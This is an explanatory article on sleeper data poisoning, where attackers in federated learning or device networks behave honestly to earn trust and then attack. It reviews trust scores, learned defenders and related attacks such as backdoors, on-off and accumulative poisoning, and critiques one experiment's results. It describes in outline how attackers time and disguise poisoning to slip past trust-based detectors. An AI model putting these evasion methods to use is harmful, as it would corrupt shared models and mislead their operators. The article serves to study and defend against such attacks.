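# Sleeper data poisoning: why detectors that learn from past behaviour fail when the attack begins

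## How training can be poisoned and how defenders judge participants

In sleeper data poisoning, an attacker takes part in training a machine-learning system, behaves honestly long enough to earn trust, and then begins to send harmful data. Many defences rely on past behaviour to judge participants, so the attacker appears trustworthy when the attack begins. The same attack can occur in other systems that rely on trust between strangers, such as networks of devices that vote on which transactions are valid.

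Poisoning means corrupting a model through the data or updates it learns from. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe an old case involving a spam filter that learned from the mail it received. Attackers put words from ordinary emails into their spam, so the filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and rated legitimate mail as more likely to be spam. The attackers didn't need to break into the system, because the filter learned from mail that anyone could send.

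How visible an attack is depends partly on the attacker's goal. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish untargeted attacks, which make the model worse at everything; targeted attacks, which cause errors on chosen inputs; and backdoors, which make the model behave harmfully only when a chosen condition (the trigger) is met. An untargeted attack shows up as falling accuracy, while a good backdoor may not show up in ordinary testing.

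### One round of federated learning

Federated learning gives outsiders an ongoing role in training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it at Google for use with phones, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Everything a person types could help train a keyboard to predict the next word, but that includes passwords, and few people would want all of it on a company's server. Federated learning therefore keeps the data on the phones and sends the model to them. Google later used the method for its Android keyboard. *FLTrust*, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), also mentions its use by a bank to predict credit risk and by a group of more than ten drug companies.

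Training proceeds in rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the participating devices, called clients, and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters).
2. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data, which shifts the numbers a little.
3. Each client sends back the shift, called an update. The data stay where they are.
4. The server combines the updates by some formula, the aggregation rule, and applies the result to the model.

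McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, in which a client holding n_k of the n training examples gets weight n_k/n. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and propose to move one parameter by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, the server moves it by 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.01.

The server cannot look at the clients' data, because the arrangement exists to keep that data private. It also cannot easily check the updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that nothing in an update proves it was computed correctly from real data, and that redoing the computation would defeat the purpose of sharing out the work. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique in which each client masks its update so that the server learns only the combined result. Goldblum and colleagues note that this makes it impossible to screen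 individual contributions.

An attacker who controls a client, either by creating a fake one or by taking over a real device, can therefore choose its data, its labels and the update it sends. But each client supplies only a small part of the training, which limits the attacker's influence.

### Byzantine participants

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, including coordinated lies. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) introduced the term in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with ordinary unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

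Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to training. Their Byzantine workers know the server's aggregation rule and what the honest workers have sent, and they can coordinate. If the server uses a plain average, a single Byzantine worker can set the result to any value. For example, if nine workers report 1 and a tenth reports 991, the average is 100. Weighting the workers differently does not prevent this if every worker has a fixed, nonzero weight.

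A Byzantine participant can send anything at all, including good updates for months. A sleeper is therefore a Byzantine participant that behaves well until it attacks.

### What a defender can look at

A defender who wants to tell honest participants from malicious ones has roughly three kinds of evidence.

The least demanding way to judge participants is to compare each update with the others from the same round. Most robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average with something that discounts outliers, work this way. The comparison assumes that honest updates resemble each other, but often they don't, because each phone holds data on one person's habits. An honest client with unusual data can therefore look like an attacker. The comparison can also get harder near the end of training, when honest updates shrink towards zero and an attacker can shrink its own to match. In *Secure-CHG*,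 Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one well-known rule with a fifth of the clients training on deliberately wrong labels. The defence held for about 20 rounds, but over the next 30 the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average. So an attacker may gain from waiting even when the defender keeps no record of how far to trust each participant.

A defender can also test updates against trusted data. In FLTrust, designed by Cao and colleagues, the service provider collects a small clean dataset by hand (fewer than 100 examples sufficed in their tests), computes its own update from it, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. A simpler version applies a client's update and checks whether accuracy on the trusted data rises or falls. Both methods need trusted data that resemble the clients' data, which are hard to collect when the clients' data are secret. An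 accuracy test is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor if none of the test examples contains the trigger.

The defender can also keep a record of each participant's behaviour, since one odd update from a client proves little but a long run of slightly odd ones may be enough to suspect it. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) combines all three kinds of evidence: the direction and size of each update, its effect on accuracy on a small validation set, and a belief about each client that carries over from round to round.

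During the dormant phase, the period when a sleeper sends honest updates, all of this evidence correctly counts in its favour. Once it attacks, a comparison or a test on trusted data starts afresh with the new update, and only the record still includes the earlier good behaviour. The record is therefore the natural thing for a sleeper to exploit, so defences that rely on it need a closer look.

### Trust scores

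Defenders usually summarise a participant's past behaviour in a number called a trust score, which they use to set how much influence the participant gets. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the participant, from reputation, which is what others have come to think of the participant. A trust score measures reputation, and the defender hopes that this matches the participant's trustworthiness.

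The Beta form of the score counts good and bad observations:

trust = α/(α+β)

Here α counts the good observations and β the bad ones, both usually starting from 1, so a newcomer scores 1/2. The formula comes from *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), which was designed with online shops and auctions in mind. In the paper's example, seven good observations and one bad one give α = 8 and β = 2, for a score of 0.8. The score is the average of the Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about an unknown probability, which gives the system its name.

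A single reputation score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A newcomer scores 0.5, and so does a participant with 49 good and 49 bad observations. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) therefore keeps a separate figure for uncertainty, 2/(r+s+2), where r and s are the amounts of good and bad evidence. This figure is 1 for the newcomer and 0.02 for the other participant. It helps a defender to be careful with newcomers, but it doesn't help against a sleeper, who has supplied plenty of evidence, all of it good.

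The other common form is a moving average:

T_new = λT_old + (1−λ)s

In this formula, s is the latest observation, scored for instance from 0 to 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the past counts. With λ = 0.9, a participant at 0.80 who scores 1 in the next round moves to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82. An observation made k rounds ago has weight (1−λ)λ^k, so old behaviour counts for less each round but its weight never reaches zero. Che and colleagues use this formula in their early-stage filter, where s measures how closely a client's update agrees with the centre of the group.

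The plain Beta form gives old and new evidence equal weight. It assumes that each participant has a fixed probability of behaving well, which the defender estimates. That assumption may be reasonable for a faulty sensor, but a sleeper breaks it because its probability of behaving well changes on the day it chooses. Jøsang and Ismail allowed for change by adding a forgetting factor, which shrinks old counts before adding new ones. The idea is still in use. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) rates AI agents and online tools with a Beta score in which evidence loses half its weight every three days. With or without the forgetting factor, a score built on a long memory is slow to fall.

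Defenders use the scores in different ways. Some exclude anyone below a threshold. *FLARE* (2025) multiplies each client's update by its reputation, so a client with a low score still contributes a little. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) uses reputation to pick clients for each round, and lowers the reputation of everyone in a round that went badly. Honest clients who shared the round with an attacker also lose reputation, at least for a while.

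### Defences that learn

In the formulas above, somebody chose λ and the threshold by hand. A learned defence instead has rules fitted to experience. It may be a classifier, trained on examples of honest and malicious behaviour to tell them apart, or a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation.

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a policy. A program, the agent, receives a description of the situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a number (the reward) that rates the result. Over many repetitions, it becomes more likely to take actions that brought more reward in similar states. It must also try some actions at random, which is called exploration, to find out whether actions it seldom takes would work better.

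Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar (2025), in *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT*, trained defenders of this sort on a simulated network of 16 devices that validate transactions together. The state is a list of 16 numbers, including the average and spread of the trust scores. The action is to shrink the committee of trusted devices by a tenth, enlarge it by a tenth, or leave it alone. Most of the reward depends on how well the system identifies the attackers, with an extra penalty for each one it misses. The agents start by choosing every action at random and end by choosing about one in twenty that way. The system still judges each device by its Beta trust score and classifies it as malicious if the score is below 0.45.

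Palit gives the agent more direct control, since its actions raise, lower or hold the trust of individual clients. Its reward rises with accuracy and correct penalties, and falls with successful attacks and penalties for honest clients. Both rewards depend on knowing which clients are attackers. A real server doesn't have that information, so this kind of training needs simulated attackers.

### Counting hits and false alarms

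To judge a detector, researchers compare its verdicts with the truth. A true positive (TP) is an attacker that the detector flags, a false positive (FP) is an honest participant that it flags by mistake, and a false negative (FN) is an attacker that it misses. Three measures follow:

- Precision is TP/(TP+FP), the share of flagged participants who really are attackers.
- Recall is TP/(TP+FN), the share of attackers that the detector flags.
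- The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN), which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

If 5 of 20 participants are attackers, and a detector flags 4 of them along with 2 honest participants, its precision is 4/6, or 0.67, its recall is 4/5, or 0.80, and its F1 is 8/(8+2+1), or 0.73. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a detector that never flags anyone is right about 15 of the 20 participants and scores 75%, while its F1 is 0. A detector that flags everyone has an F1 of 10/(10+15), or 0.40, so a detector with an F1 well below 0.40 does worse than flagging everyone.

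F1 does not measure how long detection takes. Against a sleeper, the defender also needs to know the detection delay, which is the number of rounds between the start of the attack and the attacker's exclusion.

### A sleeper attack from start to finish

Fraudsters were earning trust to abuse it before anyone trained models on phones. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

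A sleeper might join a training run at round 1 and send honest updates for 60 rounds. Its trust score would climb, the server would pick it more often or give its updates more weight, and the model would benefit from its work. A behaviour-based detector, which classifies participants by what it has observed them do, would have no misbehaviour to detect during those rounds.

The sleeper activates at round 61, meaning that its harmful behaviour begins. Its updates now damage the model, and they carry all the weight it has earned. In the network that Padia and colleagues simulated, activated sleepers also lower the trust scores of honest devices, so the defender's evidence gets worse when it matters most.

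Suppose the server excludes the sleeper at round 66, a detection delay of five rounds. How realistic that delay is depends largely on what the defender can observe. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly, and their score detected 95% of them before the simulation ended. In that simulation, however, the other agents could see each wrong answer and reported it truthfully, whereas a federated server can observe at most an update.

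Excluding the sleeper stops further harm but leaves five rounds of bad updates in the model. Defenders usually repair the model by going back to a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy, and training again from there. To choose the right checkpoint, they have to know when the attack began, which is harder than knowing that it happened. A checkpoint from round 63 already contains some of the poison, while going back to round 40 discards 20 rounds of honest updates, including the sleeper's.

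## Sleeper attacks and other delayed attacks told apart

Several kinds of attack do their damage long after the attacker first appears, and their names overlap. Padia and colleagues call their version time-delayed poisoning and its participants sleeper agents, while other researchers use "Sleeper Agent" for an attack in which no participant earns trust. The differences matter because a defence that works against one can be useless against another.

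A sleeper attack meets three conditions:

1. During the dormant phase, the participant sends what an honest participant would send.
2. It switches deliberately: it behaves well in order to attack later, and it chooses when to start.
3. The attack uses standing (trust, weight or a position) that the good behaviour earned.

The attack that Padia and colleagues simulated meets all three. About 5 of the 16 devices are attackers. For 25 episodes they do their work correctly, which raises their trust scores and may get them onto the committee. They then use those positions to jointly attack the trust scores of honest devices, and the attack is stronger when there are more attackers.

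Because of the first condition, any warning before activation has to come from something other than the sleeper's contributions, such as signs that one person registered twenty of the clients.

The third condition ties the attack to how a system assigns influence. If a server averages all updates with fixed weights, a client gains no extra weight by behaving well for 60 rounds. The client may have other reasons to wait, but its attack doesn't rely on earned trust, so changing how the system computes trust would not affect the attack.

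### Three hard cases

Suppose a client is honest for 49 rounds and an intruder takes over the phone in round 50. The intruder chooses when to attack and inherits the client's standing, but nobody behaved well in order to attack later, so strictly the case fails the second condition. This makes no difference for detection, because the server receives good updates and then bad ones from the same account, just as it would with a sleeper. It matters after the attack, because the owner can clean the phone and rejoin. It also matters for deterrence, because a system can discourage sleepers by making standing slow to earn. A sleeper has to do 49 rounds of useful work for its standing, while an intruder gets the same standing by breaking in.

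Salimitari, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks*, describe a related case in which the device is not compromised, but someone alters its data on the way to the hub that collects it. They conclude that the defender should then ask how far to trust the data rather than the device.

Suppose a phone changes hands and the new owner writes in Portuguese instead of English. The client's updates shift suddenly and permanently. These updates are legitimate, and a keyboard model meant to serve both owners should learn from them. But the shift can look just like an activation, so a detector that reacts to change alone will flag the client as an attacker. The defender can check whether the new updates harm the model on trusted data, but this helps little if the trusted data contain no Portuguese.

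An attacker that joins late and attacks at once is easier to classify because it has no dormant phase and has earned no trust, but it can still do a lot of harm. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) includes a set of experiments in which malicious clients could take part only from round 75 onwards, and concludes that an attacker does best to have as many clients as possible available in the late rounds.

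Systems that start newcomers with little influence have some protection against the late joiner, which is one reason an attacker might become a sleeper instead. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) describes a network in which newcomers start with a reputation of zero. In one simulation, a malicious participant reformed at epoch 100 and reached the average reputation of good participants only around epoch 360. Another participant turned from good to malicious at epoch 100. Its reputation dropped fast but took until about epoch 260 to settle at the level of the bad participants.

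### Attacks that resemble it

An on-off attacker alternates between good and bad conduct. Salimitari and colleagues describe these attacks by the ratio of quiet time to attacking time, such as 2:1 or 3:1, and say the attacker is trying to pass off its attacks as temporary noise. Ordinary trust scores either fall too slowly during the bad spells or recover too quickly once good conduct resumes.

Suppose that an attacker misbehaves in every fourth round, and that the defender recognises every attack, scoring it 0 and each honest round 1. A moving average with λ = 0.9 then settles into a cycle between about 0.71 and 0.79, and a Beta score without forgetting approaches 0.75. Both scores stay well above a threshold like the 0.45 that Padia and colleagues used, even though the defender detects every attack.

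A sleeper switches from honest to malicious behaviour once, whereas an on-off attacker switches back and forth and so leaves a record of repeated lapses. The literature often confuses the two. Salimitari and colleagues introduce on-off attacks by describing an adversary who behaves honestly for a while to gain trust, which is the sleeper's pattern. However, they exclude very high ratios of honest behaviour because they think it unrealistic that an adversary would be honest most of the time. This exclusion seems hasty, since a sleeper begins with a long honest spell. *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) classes alternating attacks in federated learning as a form of collusion, while *FLARE* lists the same behaviour under "adaptive attacks" in its threat model.

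Slow poisoning has no honest phase, because every step does a little harm. Padia and colleagues simulated another attacker that has five strategies, including slow poisoning, and mostly repeats whichever has worked best so far. When it uses slow poisoning, it lowers the trust of honest devices in steps too small to trigger a threshold. Alipour and Amiri describe a group version, in which each client's update stays close to an honest one but the combined effect is large.

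A long memory helps the defender against slow poisoning. Suppose an attacker's updates lean in a harmful direction by a tenth of the normal spread among honest updates. One such update is almost no evidence of an attack. But if the variation is independent from round to round, the average of 900 updates has a standard error of one-thirtieth of that spread, so the lean is three standard errors and hard to explain by chance. The same long average would be slow to react to a sleeper.

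In accumulative poisoning, the attacker prepares the model instead of building a reputation. The attacker feeds in data that look harmless and barely change the model's accuracy, but that move its parameters to a point where one particular later batch (the trigger batch) does great damage. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. After 20,000 clean training steps and 1,000 steps of preparation, the model's accuracy was 82.09%. A single step on the trigger batch cut that to 27.66%, although the batch was clean. Without preparation, a poisoned batch cut accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

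Those figures come from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker could alter the updates directly and knew the state of the model. When Pang and colleagues simulated online learning, where the attacker could only make slight changes to the training images, the largest drops were about 12 percentage points, or about 2 to 6 points with a tenth of each batch poisoned. So the danger depends a good deal on how much the attacker controls.

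*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that the preparation is difficult to spot because the attack spreads its effect over many states of the model, which avoids conspicuous changes to the data. Four anomaly detection methods that Pang and colleagues tried rated the preparatory samples as less suspicious than ordinary poisoned ones. However, the attack relies on the monitor checking accuracy only after an update has been applied. A server that first tried each update on a copy of the model could detect the collapse and refuse the update. This takes extra computation, which systems that learn in real time often try to limit.

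This attack does not meet the first condition for a sleeper attack, because its early contributions are already part of the damage. Rolling the model back to just before the trigger batch would leave it just as fragile, whereas a sleeper's early updates are safe to keep.

In deferred poisoning, the model trains normally and does well on clean test data, but small disturbances in its inputs cause it to fail. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that reads speed-limit signs correctly in testing but misreads them in fog or rain. The poisoned data keep the model's error low on each training example but make it rise steeply on inputs that differ slightly from that example. Nobody has to trigger the failure, because these disturbances occur in ordinary use.

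The poison reduced accuracy in some of He and colleagues' tests but not others, although they describe the clean and poisoned models as almost equally accurate. The ResNet18 network scored 0.72 on the TinyImageNet image collection with or without the poison. The accuracy of another network, VGG16, on the CIFAR-10 collection fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which a developer who knew what to expect would probably notice. Adding random noise to the test images made the problem clearer, with the clean VGG16 model scoring 0.80 and the poisoned one 0.45. A developer can run a test like that before releasing the model.

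A backdoor attack is delayed because the model misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, not because a participant waits before attacking. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) mentions a traffic-sign classifier that mistook stop signs with a certain sticker for speed-limit signs.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) present an attack of this kind in *Sleeper Agent*. They altered 1% of the training images so slightly that people could hardly see the changes. The trigger, a small colourful patch, appeared nowhere in the training data. The resulting model kept nearly all its accuracy on ordinary images but misclassified about 85% of the images of the chosen class that carried the patch. The attacker needs no standing and does not start by behaving honestly, so this is not a sleeper attack despite the name. A sleeper could, however,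 combine the two by using its earned influence to plant a backdoor.

| Attack | Who or what sleeps | What ends the sleep | Evidence during the dormant phase | Defence that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper | A participant | Its decision to attack | None in its contributions | Detecting the change after activation |
| On-off | A participant, repeatedly | Its decision, each time | None at first; earlier lapses later on | A record that is slow to forgive |
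| Slow poisoning | Nothing | Does not apply | No dormant phase; weak evidence from the start | Long-run averages for each participant |
| Accumulative poisoning | A weakness in the model | The trigger batch, during training | Faint, such as a small loss of accuracy | Trying each update on a copy of the model |
| Deferred poisoning | A weakness in the model | Noise or tampering, during use | Fragility, and sometimes lower accuracy | Testing the model on disturbed inputs |
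| Backdoor | A behaviour in the model | The trigger, during use | Little in ordinary tests | Examining the training data or the model |

### The same pattern in reputation systems

Researchers studying file sharing and online markets knew about sleepers long before anyone worried about them in federated learning. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2004), Feldman, Lai and colleagues listed "traitors" among the problems particular to these networks, along with identities that anyone can create freely.

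Awasthi and Singh (2016), in *Absolute Trust*, simulated the pattern in a file-sharing network of 100 computers, or peers. Their "unpredictable peers" share genuine files until they have earned a good reputation, then behave maliciously. One of the systems they tested, PowerTrust, elects the most reputable peers as "power nodes" and gives them a major part in calculating other peers' reputations. Some unpredictable peers were elected and then misused the position. With 10% of the network malicious from the start, the share of genuine downloads under PowerTrust fell rapidly once unpredictable peers made up 25%. Awasthi and Singh's own system, which has no power nodes, did better. A power node that turns malicious can also distort the evidence about other peers, much as activated sleepers do in the network of Padia and colleagues.

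In online markets, a seller who no longer needs a good reputation may use it all up by cheating and then leave, which *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) calls a "sudden exit". The paper also describes sellers who are honest in many small sales and then cheat in a large one, and sellers who keep cheating until other buyers hear about it. Losing a reputation is a weak punishment because the seller may come back under a new name.

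Gaur and Sharma compared existing reputation systems and found no feasible solution to sudden exit. They propose tying the growth of a seller's reputation to the value of the goods sold, so that the seller must deal honestly in many sales, including large ones, before its reputation is worth abusing. They accept that this fails when the final fraud is valuable enough.

Their reasoning applies fairly strongly to machine learning. A seller who plans to stay in business has a reason to protect their reputation, but a training run has a last round. As that round approaches, a good reputation in the run becomes less useful to every participant, so an attacker has less and less reason to preserve it.

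## The experiment in which three learned defenders failed

In a paper posted on 28 December 2025, Padia and colleagues tested three learned defenders against five kinds of attack. All three failed against sleepers, scoring lower than if they had accused every device on the network. The experiment has flaws, some of which change what the failure means.

### The simulated network

Each run starts with 16 devices, five of which the simulator randomly makes malicious. Padia and colleagues give every device a Beta trust score with α = β = 8, which comes to 0.5, and then add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.12. The threshold for calling a device malicious is 0.45, only 0.05 below the starting score, so the noise alone puts about a third of the devices under it before any of them has acted.

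When the system confirms that a device acted maliciously, it shrinks α and raises β, so trust should be harder to earn than to lose. The system chooses the committee that validates transactions by drawing a random number from each device's Beta distribution and taking the devices with the highest draws. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours trusted devices but occasionally selects those with short or mixed records.

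Each episode has 100 steps. In the sleeper runs, the attack begins after 25 episodes and lasts for the remaining 75. Runs with the other attacks last 50 episodes.

All three defenders receive the same description of the network and have the same three actions, which only adjust the size of the committee. They differ in how they learn. The simplest, tabular Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

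Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate η (0.1 in this experiment) sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ (0.99) makes later rewards count for less.

The deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate the value of an action in a new state from similar states encountered in training. The multi-agent defender runs one such learner on each of the 16 devices, and all of them share the same network parameters and receive the same reward. Five of the learners run on the attackers' own devices, where a real attacker could presumably interfere with them.

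### The results

These are the F1 scores for detecting malicious devices:

| Attack | What the attackers do | Q-learning | Deep Q-network | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Disrupt trust scores at random, each on its own | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Collusive | Raise each other's trust and lower that of honest devices | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive | Switch between five strategies, favouring what has worked | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
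| Byzantine | Send conflicting votes and pose as extra devices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sleeper | Behave honestly, then jointly lower the trust of honest devices | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

In the sleeper runs, the defenders earned rewards of about 4,000 to 6,000 per episode during the dormant phase, and Padia and colleagues put the defenders' F1 at 0.8 to 1.0. When the attack activated, rewards fell to around zero or below. They were still that low at episode 100, after the defenders had had 7,500 steps in which to adapt.

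### Worse than accusing everyone

With five attackers, the number missed is 5 − TP, so the F1 formula simplifies to 2TP/(TP+FP+5). A few cases show what scores like 0.16 and 0.11 can mean:

| Verdicts | Attackers flagged (of 5) | Honest devices flagged (of 11) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 5 | 11 | 0.48 |
| Catch one attacker, accuse about half of the honest devices | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Catch one attacker, accuse every honest device | 1 | 11 | 0.12 |
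| Catch two attackers, accuse every honest device | 2 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Catch three attackers, accuse every honest device | 3 | 11 | 0.32 |

Flagging everyone is the right baseline for these defenders. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a detector that cannot tell the cases apart at all gets its highest expected F1 by flagging all of them. On this network, flagging everyone gives an F1 of 10/21, or 0.48. All three defenders scored far below that against sleepers, and Q-learning's 0.50 against the collusive and adaptive attacks is barely above it.

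A defender that flagged almost no devices could have produced the same low F1 scores as one that flagged nearly all of them, so we can't tell from the scores alone what went wrong. By the formula Lipton and colleagues derive for random guessing, flagging one device at random would score 0.10 on average here, and flagging two would score 0.18.

Averaging makes the scores even harder to interpret. Padia and colleagues say they averaged the last ten episodes, which fits the fact that no single set of verdicts on this network gives an F1 of exactly 0.16 or 0.11. A defender that caught nobody in eight of those episodes and scored 0.8 in the other two would also average 0.16.

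In their counts of verdicts, Padia and colleagues report many false positives and almost no honest devices correctly cleared. They also write that all the honest devices ended up misclassified. If the system flagged all 11, a score of 0.16 means it caught between one and two sleepers on average, and 0.11 means about one.

So the trust scores still separated the two groups fairly well, but they rated the sleepers as more trustworthy than the honest devices. If the system flagged all 11 honest devices and one of the five sleepers, reversing its verdicts would flag only the other four sleepers, for an F1 of 0.89. But a defender would have to know that the scores had flipped, and reversing them on a healthy network would flag the honest devices.

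The attack explains the flip. After activation, the simulator directly lowers the trust of honest devices. The sleepers target about four of the 11 honest devices, preferring those with high trust. All 11 ended up below 0.45, so the targets must have changed over time. That would happen if the sleepers moved on to the next most trusted device whenever one lost trust.

### The defenders had no action that could help

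The defenders can change the size of the committee, but not the trust rule, the threshold, or how much one device's report can hurt another. A defender can therefore improve its F1 only if changing the committee's size changes the trust scores.

Even a defender that knew, at episode 26, exactly which devices were sleepers could do little with that knowledge. If it shrank the committee, the sleepers would probably be among the most trusted devices and keep their seats. If it enlarged the committee to include all 16 devices, honest devices would outnumber sleepers 11 to 5. That might protect the validation of transactions, but the sleepers would still lower the trust scores of honest devices, and the system would still flag those devices.

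A larger committee may help indirectly if devices earn trust mainly by serving on it, because more honest devices could then earn back the trust they lose to the attack. Padia and colleagues don't give the size of the gain or the loss, so we can't tell whether the gains could ever keep pace with the losses, though the defenders' failure to recover suggests not.

This makes the experiment weak evidence about learning. The defenders' reward depended on the true identities of the attackers, so it dropped when the sleepers activated, a clearer warning than any real defender would get. The defenders then had 75 episodes to find a better policy. If none of the available policies was much better, a better learning algorithm would have failed too.

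The similarity of the scores also supports this. Q-learning tied with the deep Q-network at 0.16, even though its table must have stayed almost entirely empty. It divides each of the 16 numbers that describe the network into 5 or 10 bands, which makes about 1.2 trillion possible states, and it can visit at most 10,000 of them in a sleeper run.

The defenders also could not easily have learned to prepare during the dormant phase. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, and activation comes 2,500 steps after the start. Each run contains only one activation, so a defender never reaches a second dormant phase where it could use what it learned from the attack.

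### How much did the earned trust matter?

As Padia and colleagues describe the attack, the sleepers exploit their committee seats, and their complaints against honest devices carry extra weight because the system trusts them. But the formula they give for the damage is simpler:

trust of an honest device ← its current trust − (number of attackers × a fixed amount)

It has no term for the attackers' own trust or their place on the committee, so taken literally it implies that five devices with no reputation would do just as much damage.

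The collusive attack offers a rough comparison, because it lowers honest devices' trust by a formula of the same form but starts at once. The defenders scored between 0.50 and 0.85 against it. The two attacks also differ in strength, frequency and length of run, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap between those scores and the sleeper results is due to the 25 episodes of good behaviour.

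Earned trust probably helped keep the sleepers' own scores above 0.45, but it can hardly explain why they stayed there until episode 100. Suppose a sleeper gained one good observation in each of its 2,500 honest steps, giving α = 2,508 and β = 8. If each attacking step then counted as one bad observation, its trust would fall below 0.45 after about 3,060 steps, or around episode 56. Padia and colleagues don't say whether trust was reset in every episode. If it was, two bad observations would be enough to bring a device that started at 0.5 below 0.45. The most likely explanation is that the simulator did not record most of the sleepers' attacks as misbehaviour. If so, no rule for updating trust from recorded behaviour would have caught them.

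Padia and colleagues instead blame trust systems that weight recent behaviour heavily, and suggest longer memory as one possible remedy. But the Beta score in their simulation discounts old evidence only by shrinking the α of a device it has confirmed as malicious. A longer memory would also tend to protect a sleeper. Their other main suggestion, to look for sudden changes in behaviour, fits the problem better.

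### Numbers that do not fit together

The most puzzling result is the F1 of 0.8 before the attack. With five attackers, a detector has to flag at least four of them to reach that score, so at least four sleepers must have had trust below 0.45 while they were behaving perfectly. This contradicts Padia and colleagues' finding that the sleepers' trust rose above 0.9 in this phase, and their remark that the sleepers' honest behaviour gave no signal for detection.

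The reported rewards are consistent with the high F1, so it is not just a slip in the text. Apart from a smaller throughput term, a defender earns 70 × F1 per step and loses 3 for each attacker it misses. A defender that flags four of the five attackers and one honest device has an F1 of 0.8. Over a 100-step episode it earns 5,600 − 300 = 5,300, which is within the reported range.

Perhaps the simulator lowered the trust of any device labelled malicious, whatever it did. Or the code may have measured how well the system recognised honest devices instead of malicious ones. As Lipton and colleagues point out, swapping the two classes can change F1 a great deal. If the system trusted all 16 devices during the dormant phase, the F1 for recognising honest ones would be 22/(22+5), or 0.81, and the reward would be about 5,700 − 1,500 = 4,200. Both figures fall within the reported ranges, although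 this explanation doesn't account for F1 scores close to 1.0. A plot of individual trust scores would help settle the question, but the paper's 19 figures don't include one.

The collapse would be real on either reading. If the final scores measured how well the defenders recognised honest devices, 0.16 would mean that only one or so of the 11 was still trusted.

The paper also has smaller discrepancies. Padia and colleagues give the F1 after activation as 0.22 to 0.32 in a diagram of the sleeper attack, but as 0.11 to 0.16 in the text and the results table. The formula gives the higher range if the system accuses every honest device and catches two or three sleepers, so that range may come from single episodes or from a different run. The introduction also gives the deep Q-network's score against collusion as 0.62, while the figure elsewhere is 0.68. The defenders still fail, since even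 0.32 is well below 0.48, but these discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

### One run, with the answers supplied

Padia and colleagues report results from a single random seed, 42. The seed fixes the chance events in a simulation, such as which devices are malicious and which of them start with low trust. Averaging the last ten episodes smooths out some noise, but the same chance events affect all ten because they come from the same run.

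This is a common weakness. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, and judged that two-thirds did not properly examine how results vary between training runs. They recommend at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims. Their review excluded tabular and multi-agent learning, but the reason for repeating runs applies to those methods too.

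With only one seed, the difference between 0.16 and 0.11 could be due to chance. So could the main evidence for a more prominent claim in the paper, that several learners do better than one against attackers who coordinate. That evidence is largely the result of 0.85 against 0.68 in the collusive attack. Chance is a less likely explanation for the collapse against sleepers, which is much larger and affects all three defenders.

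The defenders also had information that a real defender would lack. The reward depends on knowing who the attackers are, and so do two of the 16 numbers that describe the network. One of those two numbers is the true ratio of honest to malicious devices, which is always 11 to 5, so it can't help a defender tell the devices apart or notice an attack.

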